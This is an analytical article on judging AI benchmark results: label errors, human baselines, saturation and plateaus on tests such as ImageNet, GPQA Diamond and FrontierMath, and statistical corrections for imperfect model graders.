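Some disagreement that looks like a difference of opinion comes from missing information. Xiao, Zhao and Shu (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding*, re-examined posts labelled with their authors' attitudes to subjects such as abortion and feminism. To each post they added others by the same author, usually two, and had three annotators discuss each case until they agreed. The new labels differed from the old ones on 156 of 491 posts (31.7%), and on 28 of 120 posts (23.3%) in a second dataset about positive and negative sentiment. For example, many posts on abortion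 used a hashtag calling for the repeal of Ireland's eighth amendment. The people who wrote them supported legal abortion but were often labelled as opposing it.

With the additional posts, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B each matched more than 87% of the new labels. The apparent limit on these tasks was partly due to annotators and models seeing so little of each author's writing. Some of the changed labels may be wrong, because the method assumes authors keep the same attitude from one post to the next. An old label may also have been a fair reading of the single post, even if it was wrong about the author.

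Builders can avoid much of this confusion by deciding in advance what a label records. Declerck and colleagues advise them to choose either descriptive guidelines, under which annotators give their own views, or prescriptive guidelines, under which annotators apply one stated view. They also advise builders to document the choice.

### What a superhuman claim needs

A claim that a model outperforms people needs a stated group of people, equal conditions for both sides, and a reference more accurate than the people it is used to rank.

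The choice of answer key matters because people can lose points for correct answers. If the key is one annotator's label, the people in the earlier example score 82% even though they are right 90% of the time. If the key is the majority view, a model trained to predict that view gains points on every item where the majority is mistaken, while people who noticed the mistake lose points. The safest answer keys come from sources that don't depend on the people being compared, such as later outcomes, proofs, measurements, and verdicts from specialists who had more time and information.

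A claim of superhuman performance also has to specify how the human group's answers are combined. Against a perfect key, five people who are each right 90% of the time have an average score of 90% and a majority-vote score of 99.1%. A model that scores 95% is above the average but below the majority vote. Both comparisons are fair, but "better than one annotator" and "better than a panel of five" are different claims.

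### Certifying accuracy without the correct labels

Sometimes no reference more accurate than human labels is available. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) shows that, under two assumptions, repeated human labels can still support a claim that a model beats the average annotator. The method calculates an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's, then checks whether the model's lower bound is higher than the annotator's upper bound.

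For the people, start from the fact that two annotators with the correct answer always agree. If an annotator is at least as likely to be right when another one is, the chance that both are right is no lower than the product of their accuracies. It follows that

average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between pairs of annotators)

where the pairs include each annotator paired with themselves, which counts as full agreement. Leaving those pairs out gives a tighter but approximate bound. Agreement of 82% then limits the average annotator to 90.6%, just above the true 90% in the earlier example.

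The model's agreement with the majority label is a lower bound on its true accuracy as long as, on items where the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct answer as the majority's wrong one. The 95% model matches the majority of five on 94.2% of items. This is above 90.6%, so the method correctly shows that the model is better than the average annotator.

Xu and colleagues applied this to SNLI, a language inference dataset with 10,000 test items and five labels for each. The approximate bound on the average annotator's accuracy was 87.9%, which corresponds to two annotators agreeing about 77% of the time. The full bound was 90.4%. SemBERT, a model from 2020, matched 91.9% of the majority labels, which is above both bounds. On film reviews labelled positive or negative, the human bound was 93.9%. BERT-large scored 94.9%, but with only 1,821 test items, that margin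 was too small to certify that it outperformed people. With five grades of sentiment, the best model reached 59.1% against a human bound of 66.0%. That result is inconclusive, because a model can score below the human bound and still be better than people.

The certificate fails when the model repeats mistakes that people share. Suppose a fifth of the items in a two-option test are trick questions that 70% of people get wrong, and people answer the rest correctly 95% of the time. The average person is right on 82% of all items. A model that always gives the popular answer misses every trick question and gets the rest right, so its accuracy is 80%.

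Pairs of people agree on 58% of the trick questions and 90.5% of the others, or 84% overall, so the bound on human accuracy is √0.84, or 91.7%. The model matches the majority of five people on 96.6% of the items. The method therefore certifies the model as superhuman, even though it is slightly less accurate than the average person. The bound on human accuracy still holds, but the bound on the model's accuracy fails because the model is almost always wrong when the majority is.

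Language models learn largely from human writing, so they are likely to share some misconceptions with annotators. Xu and colleagues tested their two assumptions on a task with known answers, in which people identified the most common colour or shape in a picture, and both held. But their image models were trained on correct answers, so they had little opportunity to learn people's mistakes. Xu and colleagues advise users to collect some correct labels and check the assumptions on their own task. The most useful items to check are those where the model agrees with the majority of annotators but a minority disagrees, because shared mistakes are hard to detect in other items.

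### The quality of human baselines

Even with a good answer key, a claim of superhuman performance can fail because of how researchers measured human performance. Declerck and colleagues examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems outscored people on six of them, but the systems answered the full test sets, while people usually answered a sample of 100 items. If the human score of 89% on one task, BoolQ, comes from 100 items, its 95% confidence interval is about 81% to 94%. The best of the leading systems scored 92.4%, which is inside that interval.

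The human scores also came from different procedures. Most tasks used a majority vote, but one averaged individual scores. Reported pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and low pay may have led to careless work. Careful readers could also lose points because of flaws in some answer keys. In one reading task, "mass of the object" was marked correct and "the object's mass" incorrect. A system trained on thousands of similar examples can learn such quirks, but a person who has seen 20 or 30 can't. The paper concludes that these results don't show whether the systems were superhuman.

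Testing conditions alone can change whether a model outperforms people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people 960 two-option questions about images from ten benchmarks. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either only after the image or both before and after it. Accuracy was 66.9% with a brief view and no advance question, and 81.0% with unlimited time and the question in advance. On one benchmark the difference was 24 points. Of 20 models, 13 beat people under the first set of conditions, and six beat people under the second.

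Even the best conditions in the study could have been better. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people scored 60.6%, compared with 98.95% in the benchmark's own report. The two scores used different selections of items and different answer formats, but a more important difference may be that participants in the new study couldn't zoom in. A model that beats 60.6% may have had a better view of the image. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom on such tasks, or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

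Most reports of human baselines give too little detail for a reader to notice such problems. Among 101 reports on image-question benchmarks, Kang and colleagues found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues) reviewed 284 papers in which people judged long texts and found that these also frequently omitted details of the procedure.

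A "human" score can also come from very few people. In *HUME*, humans averaged 77.6 and ranked fourth among 13 models. The annotators were the paper's authors, all men aged 20 to 35 who work with language technology. Two of them did each English task, and one did each task in other languages. On Arabic sentiment, the single annotator scored 95.0 and the best model 77.5. *HUME* attributes such gaps to cultural knowledge that models lack, but one person's results on a few dozen items can't show how Arabic speakers in general would do.

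Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part in any human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and give another point of reference, such as expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found noticeable differences between the standard and three developers' reports from spring 2025.

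## Judging claims of progress and saturation

When the best scores on a benchmark stop rising, people tend to conclude either that models have mastered the task or that the remaining errors are the benchmark's fault. It is also possible that the remaining items are beyond current models. All three explanations produce the same flat line. Four checks help to tell them apart:

1. Compare the top score with an audited ceiling, including the ceiling's margin of error.
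2. Read the remaining failures and count the real mistakes.
3. Correct the labels and rescore every model.
4. Look for signs that models have memorised the items or their labels.

### Three re-examinations of ImageNet

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) replaced the single label on each ImageNet validation image with a set of accepted labels, called ReaL labels. The candidates for each image were its original label and the top answer from each model in a subset chosen from 19 varied models. Human raters judged which candidates were right, and a model gets the point for naming any accepted label. Recent models gained much less on the new labels than on the old ones, so part of the reported progress had probably come from learning how ImageNet's annotators label pictures.

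In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every remaining mistake that a few top models made on a part of ImageNet that allows several labels per image. The best models scored about 97% there. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes turned out to be valid answers, which would raise a 97% model's score to about 98.5%. But another 40% were obviously wrong to the reviewers, which is still more than 1% of all the images. The researchers collected 68 of the worst mistakes into a separate test. The top models did badly on it, partly because the images were chosen from those models' own mistakes.

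The most thorough relabelling is ReImageNet, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators, gave them related classes in groups, and showed them models' suggestions. The annotators drew a box around every object that stood out at first glance. By their count, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images contain objects from several classes, and 3.8% contain nothing from any ImageNet class.

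Rescoring affected the models very differently. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own training labels, rose by only 0.05 points to 91.4%. EVA-02's lead therefore shrank from 18.8 points to 13.7. DINOv3 fell from fifth to seventh of the ten models. Some of the gains come from more generous scoring, since any correct label now earns the point.

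EVA-02's tiny gain shows how an imperfect model can reach the ceiling. These scores cover the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class. The original label is wrong on 4,150 of them, so a perfect system would score at most 91.4% against the original labels. It would probably score less, because it would have to guess which object the label names when an image shows several. EVA-02 scored 91.3%, although it misidentified about 3% of the images whose original label is right. It must therefore have reproduced the wrong label on at least 1,370 images, a third of the 4,150. It most likely learned these errors from training labels that came from the same collection process. GPT-5.4 gave a correct answer more often than EVA-02 did on the wrongly labelled images.

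Volkov and colleagues also tested the models on 38,628 crops that each contain exactly one labelled object, so a model could no longer be marked correct for naming any one of several objects. EVA-02's accuracy fell to 77.8%. The crops keep 82% of the picture on average, but remove some context and look different from the full images on which EVA-02 trained. EVA-02's near-ceiling score on full images therefore didn't carry over to a modest variation of the task.

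#### How far two relabellings agree

An audited ceiling is only as good as the audit, and ImageNet has two large ones to compare. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. By its count, 15.7% of labels are wrong under ReaL and 11.1% under ReImageNet. These three figures imply the following split:

| Verdict on the original label | Share of images |
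|---|---|
| Wrong according to both | about 6% |
| Wrong according to ReaL only | about 9% |
| Wrong according to ReImageNet only | about 5% |
| Right according to both | about 80% |

The corresponding kappa is only 0.40. If the 6% are the only wrong labels, a perfect system could score at most 94% against the original key, but if every disputed label is also wrong, the limit is 80%. A claim that a model has reached ImageNet's ceiling can't be judged without knowing which relabelling the ceiling is based on.

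Some of the disagreement between ReImageNet and ReaL comes from their labeling rules. ReImageNet's annotators marked more objects per image, so the original label was more likely to be among them. They also revised class definitions, while ReaL's raters could only accept or reject the original label and the labels that models suggested. ReImageNet's annotators aren't experts on animal species, and the suggestions they saw may have swayed them.

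Relabelling ImageNet also doesn't fix the tests that other researchers modelled on it, such as ImageNet-V2, a newer set of images collected in the same way. To estimate how many ImageNet-V2 labels are wrong, Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which GPT-5.4 and another model gave the same answer. That answer conflicted with the official labels on 11.2% of the ImageNet-V2 images, compared with 4.7% for the corrected labels on comparable ImageNet images. The difference implies at least 436 wrong labels among 6,801 images. The true number could be lower if the two models share mistakes more often on ImageNet-V2, which they might if its images are harder.

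### What cleaned benchmarks leave behind

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined which model errors remain on saturated benchmarks once the faulty questions are gone. They tested several leading models on fifteen older benchmarks, using random samples of most of them. A person then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. The researchers corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or missing information. They call the results platinum benchmarks, because a score of 100% should be possible.

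The researchers removed 26 of the 300 GSM8K questions they sampled and corrected the key of one. The remaining 274 are the basis of GSM8K-Platinum. One removed question mentions ten cattle stalls and later twenty. The paper's introduction gives an error rate of 5% for GSM8K, but its counts come to 9%. Across the fourteen text benchmarks, the researchers removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected 26 keys, so badly written questions were about twelve times as common as wrong keys.

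Leading models were already scoring about 95% on GSM8K, which is higher than the share of sound questions. They must have earned points on many of the bad questions, perhaps because they read a muddled question the way its author did. The share of bad questions can therefore overstate how many points are impossible to earn.

On most of the fifteen benchmarks, label noise explained more than half of the models' failures. But real failures remained, and on most benchmarks no model scored 100%. In one question, someone who can't find a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most models, including o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, said "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Anyone who had dismissed the last 5% of errors as label noise would have missed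 this pattern.

Nobody inspects a question during cleaning if every model gives the answer in the key, so the error counts are minimums. Removing questions can also change a benchmark substantially. Vendrow and colleagues kept 248 of 600 questions about images in VQA v2. Even a perfect score on 274 questions is consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.1%.

Faulty questions may explain less of a model's error rate in harder subjects. In *From Small to Large*, deleting the 125 disputed medical questions raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 86.8% to 89.6%. About four fifths of its error rate remained, even though deleting disputed questions tends to inflate scores. The order of the twelve models hardly changed, though DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had been tied with V4 Pro, moved 0.3 points ahead.

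### Checking labels before release

*Humanity's First Exam* did most of this work before release. It has 315 questions that should be easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong, plus four close variants of each. Four people who had not written or reviewed a question then answered it with pen and paper, without a calculator or web search. A separate reviewer decided whether each mismatched answer was the solver's mistake or a fault in the question.

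The developers dropped the 64 groups of questions whose original fewer than three of the four people had solved. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 groups (46%), mostly for ambiguity, wrong answers, grading trouble or variants that had changed the task. Requiring that a model fail would have favoured faulty questions, as it does in other benchmarks built from failures. The final test has 136 groups of four questions. People answered 90.8% of the originals correctly, and the developers attribute all their mistakes to the solvers rather than the questions. People solved only the originals, so the variants were checked only in the audit.

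The developers then had Claude Fable 5.2 review the remaining failed questions for all 18 models. It classified about 3% of the answers marked wrong as correct or defensible. That is roughly 0.3% of all answers, which would put the ceiling near 99.7%. But if these cases were spread evenly across the models, they would account for a tenth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 97%. The reviewer was itself a model, and it checked only rejected answers, so the estimate excludes wrong answers that the grader accepted.

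The benchmark has so few faults that the top five models' single-attempt scores of 96% to 98% look close to mastery. The developers also measured how often a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on all four attempts at each. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. A model that scored 97% and made its mistakes at random would pass only 61% of the groups, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain groups. Visual perception is one weak spot and accounts for 73% of the wrong answers.

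A strict measure like this still separates models whose ordinary scores have converged, but it is also more sensitive to faulty questions. If five of the 544 questions had wrong answer keys, each in a different group, the ceiling would be 99.1% on single attempts and 96.3% on the group measure, because one bad question makes its whole group impossible to pass.

### Testing a ceiling estimate on GPQA Diamond

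A ceiling estimate can be tested against the scores of later models. Top models at one stage seemed stuck at 92–93% on GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 questions. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* attributes that plateau to faulty questions. It describes an audit that found up to 12% of the questions in GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro broken, and reports that top models scored about 98% on the cleaned versions. This evidence is thin because the summary is unsigned, names no auditor and gives one figure for three benchmarks.

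The reported jump at least implies what share of GPQA Diamond's questions are broken. If models answer 98% of the sound questions correctly and earn nothing on the broken ones, a score of 92.5% means that 5.6% of the questions are broken. If they earn a quarter of the points on the broken ones by guessing, the share is 7.5%. Both figures fit an estimate that 5–10% of the questions are invalid, and a reader might conclude that the ceiling is 90–95%.

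Models have since passed that range. GPT-6 Astra leads the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, with 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers. The table shows what reaching this score requires at different rates of invalid questions.

| Share invalid | Invalid questions | Perfect on the rest, nothing on these | Perfect on the rest, guessing on these | Invalid questions on which a 96.3% model must have scored |
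|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6 | 97.0% | 97.7% | none |
| 5% | 10 | 94.9% | 96.2% | at least 2.7 |
| 10% | 20 | 89.9% | 92.4% | at least 12.7 |
| 12% | 24 | 87.9% | 90.9% | at least 16.7 |

A 5% rate of invalid questions is easily consistent with the score, but only if the model answers nearly every valid question correctly and guesses on the rest. If the rate is 10%, the model must have matched the answer key on nearly two thirds of the invalid questions, which would happen by guessing less than once in a thousand tries.

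A score above 90% means that either fewer than 10% of the questions are invalid, or a strong model can still earn points on many of the invalid ones. For example, a question with a misprinted formula can still have a recognisable answer if the other three options break a basic rule. The model may also share the question writer's misconception, or have seen the answers, which have been public since 2023. An audit that found 10% of the questions invalid could therefore still be right, but its finding doesn't mean that no model can score above 90%.

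The next check is to read the seven or so questions the model missed. If other leading models miss the same questions and agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong. Land and Bikel flagged six questions like this. If each model misses different questions, most of the misses are probably ordinary mistakes.

Either way, the benchmark is now of little use for ranking models. The standard error on 198 questions is about 1.3 points at this score level, and the top three entries are within one point of each other. Two of them are the same model at different settings, and the "max" setting came second. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* no longer covers new models, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the test as a legacy evaluation, and Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* calls it clearly saturated.

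### Why a plateau does not reveal a ceiling

The rise in GPQA Diamond scores from 92–93% to 96.3% suggests that the earlier plateau wasn't the limit. Suppose a test has 100 items, of which 10 are faulty and 20 need a skill that no current model has. Scores will flatten at 70%, then rise to 90% if a new training method supplies the missing skill. No one could have told from the earlier scores whether the missing 30 points were permanently out of reach. Scores can also pass an audited ceiling without slowing down, as they did on SWE-bench Verified.

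Running models many times on the same problems gives more information than a single score. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI did this with the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. The best single run had solved 29%. Epoch AI counted how many problems GPT-5 solved at least once as the number of runs grew.

| Runs of GPT-5 | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
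|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling added about one point less than the one before, so the curve seemed likely to level off below 50%. To check this, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 100 more times on each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

Pooling every run of every model raised the share of problems solved at least once to 57%, or 165 problems. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 that no other system had. Epoch AI guessed that further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would add 7 points and further runs of the other models 6, which gave a cap of 70%. It allowed another 10% for faulty problems, leaving 20% that were sound but probably out of reach for the models of the time.

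Epoch AI's later audit corrected or removed 43% of the problems in these tiers. That leaves 57% unchanged, the same share that models had solved at least once. If models couldn't score on any of the faulty problems, they had already solved nearly all the others, and a cap of 70% was too high for the old version. But the match may be a coincidence. Some corrections probably didn't affect the answer, so models could have solved those problems before they were corrected, and some of the sound problems may have remained unsolved. Checking this would require comparing the audit's changes with the models' results problem by problem.

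Even the audit's earlier estimate, that a third of the problems had fatal errors, leaves no room for problems that are sound but unreachable, because a third plus the 70% within reach is already over 100%. Epoch AI's method was careful, and its curves accurately describe what models could get marked correct. But models fail repeatedly on both faulty problems and very hard ones, so the split between the two depended entirely on the assumed error rate.

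More runs wouldn't have fixed this. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which a model gets right half the time. The model solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 runs and needs 709 runs for an even chance of solving it at least once. Each of the ten selected problems received 132 runs in total, which would give the model only a 12% chance. If all ten problems were like this, the 100 extra runs on each would have had a 38% chance of solving none of them.

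### What a saturation index measures

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied a single measure of saturation to 60 language-model benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the benchmark's observed ceiling. If only the first condition is established, it calls the benchmark stagnated. The definition leaves out human performance because models can outscore people and still differ from each other.

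Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap:

index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The index is 1 when the five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues classify saturation as high once the index reaches 0.7, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated.

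That count depends on an unusual choice. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of items, so they treat a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100. If the best model on that test scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is 0.82, or highly saturated. With the actual number of items, the gap is 4.5 standard errors and the index is practically zero. When they recalculated the index using actual item counts, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them remained in the same one of the five saturation categories.

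Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation distinguishes a benchmark's ceiling from a temporary plateau, but their index doesn't. Good estimates of ceilings are rare, so they use the highest observed score instead, which means the leading model is always at the ceiling. The index is 0.98 for GPQA Diamond when calculated from the top three scores (96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%) instead of five. A test of the same length on which the top models scored 40.0%, 39.8% and 39.0% would get 0.997, even though they failed most of it. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that such a high index at low scores means that models have stalled, and that a new kind of model could make the benchmark useful again.

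The index can't establish mastery either. According to the paper, saturation may be good news if the benchmark is valid and models can really do the task. But two-thirds of the benchmarks in the study had documented quality problems, such as wrong labels or contamination. These were more saturated than the rest, but they were also 21 months older on average, so the study doesn't show which factor mattered.

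Its results on the causes of saturation need similar care. Tests with more items had lower indices, but the index formula includes the number of items, so some of that relationship is automatic. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Private test sets made no detectable difference, but only four of the benchmarks had them.

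The index is a reasonable way to screen for benchmarks that no longer rank models. To judge whether models have reached a ceiling, an analyst should replace the highest observed score with an audited ceiling. Showing mastery also requires evidence beyond the benchmark's usual score, such as results from repeated attempts, altered questions or the same task in real use.

### Working through a stalled score

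Suppose the top score on a test of 1,000 free-response items has been 91.0% for a year. An audit of a random sample finds that 6% of the answer keys are wrong, so the estimated ceiling is 94%. The leading model seems to be three points short. But if the audit's interval for the error rate runs from 3% to 10%, the ceiling could be anywhere from 90% to 97%, and the comparison doesn't show whether the model has reached it.

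Specialists therefore read all 90 failures. In 52 of them, the model's answer was correct and the answer key was wrong. The other 38 are real mistakes by the model, so the claim that only label noise remains is false.

The team also has to correct the wrong keys on items that the model passed. Suppose there are 60 wrong keys in all, and the model matched five of them. Its corrected score is 910 + 52 − 5, or 957 points. The model therefore made mistakes on 43 items, five more than the team would count from its failures alone.

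Those five matches could also be a sign of contamination, since the model may have memorised the keys. To check, the team can compare the model's match rate with other models' and test whether it can recite the items from a short hint, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified. A stronger test is to give the model new items of the same kind. *Humanity's First Exam* allows a version of this, because 112 of its questions are public and 432 are private. If a future model does much better on the public questions than earlier models' results would predict, it has probably seen them.

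Suppose a new model scores 93.0% on the original test, and its developer announces that progress has resumed. If the 20 additional items marked correct have correct keys, the model has eliminated about half of the 43 real mistakes. If they have wrong keys, the model has only become better at reproducing the key's errors, and its corrected score may have fallen. The overall score is 93.0% in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart unless the developer publishes results for each item, or at least separate scores for items with correct and incorrect keys.

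## Correcting scores when the grader makes mistakes

A model can lose points because the grader misjudges its responses, even when every question is sound and every answer key is right. Developers often use a language model to grade open-ended answers and tests of whether a model responds harmfully. The grader checks each response for a property, which is correctness in a capability test and harmfulness in a harm test. Two numbers describe how reliably it does this. *Sensitivity* is the share of responses with the property that the grader identifies, and *specificity* is the share of responses without the property that it correctly marks as not having it.

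If *r* is the true rate, then

observed rate = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*)(1 − specificity)

A perfect system on a capability test has *r* = 1, so its expected score is the grader's sensitivity. If the grader accepts 93% of correct answers, the ceiling is 93%. A system that gets everything wrong still has an expected score of 1 − specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, for which expected scores range from 30% to 90%. This grader overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%. At exactly 75%, the two kinds of mistake cancel out on average.

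### The floor under measured harm rates

On a harm test, the grader's specificity sets the lowest expected rate of flagged responses. Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If a model responds harmfully 1% of the time, the grader flags 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 2.9%, of its responses. If a model never responds harmfully, the grader still flags 2%.

| True harm rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are false alarms |
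|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 17% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 2% |

This makes very safe models nearly impossible to rank. If one model responds harmfully 0.1% of the time and another 0.2%, their reported rates are 2.09% and 2.18%. With a perfect grader, about 12,000 responses from each model would put the two rates two standard errors apart. This grader would require about 216,000. Even that many won't help if the grader's specificity is 98.0% on one model's responses and 97.9% on the other's, because that alone shifts the reported rates by more than the real difference between the models does.

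Real graders can have much higher floors. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests whether systems stay safe when prompts try to bypass their safeguards, reports that its grader missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, a perfectly safe system would appear to fail 38% of the time, and a system that always failed would appear to fail 84% of the time. The developers had tuned the grader to miss few hazardous responses, which tends to cause more false alarms. They warn against reading the rates as precise and grade each system relative to a fixed reference. This comparison removes errors common to both, but according to the benchmark's documentation, the errors may vary between systems.

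### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for *r* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

*r* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 recovers the true rate of 1%. The denominator, known as *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the correction fails when J is 0 because the observed rate then contains no information about the true rate.

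The correction matters most for low rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a model that judged, with 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity, whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. At those values, a raw rate of 20% stays at 20%, but 8% becomes 5.7% and 5% becomes 2.1%.

The correction is also least certain when rates are low. Suppose people check 200 harmless responses and find that the grader wrongly flagged four. The estimated specificity is 98%, but the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. An observed rate of 2.9% is compatible with any true rate from zero to 2.4%, even if every other number is exact. With a false-alarm rate of 5.0%, the formula gives an impossible true rate of −2.5%.

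Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which in this notation is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀ + *r*² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Here *p* is the observed rate over *n* graded responses, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labelled to measure the grader's accuracy. With 10,000 graded responses and 200 labelled ones of each kind, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, larger than the 1% rate being estimated. Nearly all of this error comes from the specificity term, so it would still be 1.1 points with a million graded responses. Reducing it to 0.25 points would take about 4,000 human-labelled harmless responses.

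*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows how correction can fail with far too few labels. On one dataset, the paper estimated specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative. The paper kept the raw rates as its main results.

### Omni-MATH-2

Changing the grader can also change the ranking on a capability test. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) introduced Omni-MATH-2, a cleaned version of Omni-MATH, which is a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Five models attempted the 4,181 problems that have an exact answer and no missing figure. Two graders then compared each response with the reference answer: Omni-Judge, a small model that Omni-MATH's developers had trained for the purpose, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

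| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first with GPT-5 mini as the grader, but with Omni-Judge it ties with GPT-5, behind Kimi K2 Thinking. The gap between its scores from the two graders grows with difficulty, from 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems to 12.0 on the hardest.

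Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements about GPT-5's answers to find out which grader was right. Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of the 84 cases (96.4%) that did not come from faults in the dataset. Its most common error was treating equal expressions as different, such as 1/2 + √93/6 and (3 + √93)/6.

Omni-Judge's 96.4% error rate applies only to answers on which the two graders disagreed, and they agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers. The mathematicians didn't check those answers, so the count leaves out mistakes that both graders made. The sample also covers only GPT-5's answers, and GPT-5 comes from the same developer as GPT-5 mini.

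The two graders disagreed on many more answers than the difference in total scores shows. GPT-5's two scores differ by only one point, or about 44 answers, but Omni-Judge must have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Kimi's two scores are almost identical overall, but on the hardest quarter of the problems Omni-Judge scored it 3.9 points higher than GPT-5 mini did.

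A more capable grader doesn't help when its instructions are wrong for the question. On one problem that Ballon and colleagues had set aside, the contest awards points for a good estimate. GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 of the 20 points, but Omni-Judge marked it incorrect because it didn't equal the exact value. GPT-5 mini also rejected many strong estimates. When a reference answer listed only four of infinitely many solutions, GPT-5 mini followed its instruction to trust the reference and rejected GPT-5's complete answer.

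### How well graders match people on harmfulness

Three recent studies published enough detail to calculate both error rates of a model that grades harmfulness. *SARSteer* (2025), which is about improving the safety of models that take audio input, compared its grader's verdicts with the judgments of people who hadn't seen them. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) had two safety experts label a random sample of responses. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) checked a grader that makes a separate decision for each category of harm.

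| Study | Human-labelled sample | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 500 responses | 183 of 186 (98%) | 43 of 314 (14%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 responses | about 168 of 194 (87%) | about 10 of 76 (13%) |
| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* | 5,000 decisions | 70 of 146 (48%) | 233 of 4,854 (5%) |

In the first study, the grader and the people agreed on 90.8% of responses, with a kappa of 0.81. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then said something harmless on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous.

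The second study reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 responses and would give wrong results in the Rogan–Gladen formula. False positives are about 13% of the harmless responses, and false negatives are about 13% of the harmful ones. The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.69, so their labels are an imperfect reference, partly because people differ over what counts as harmful.

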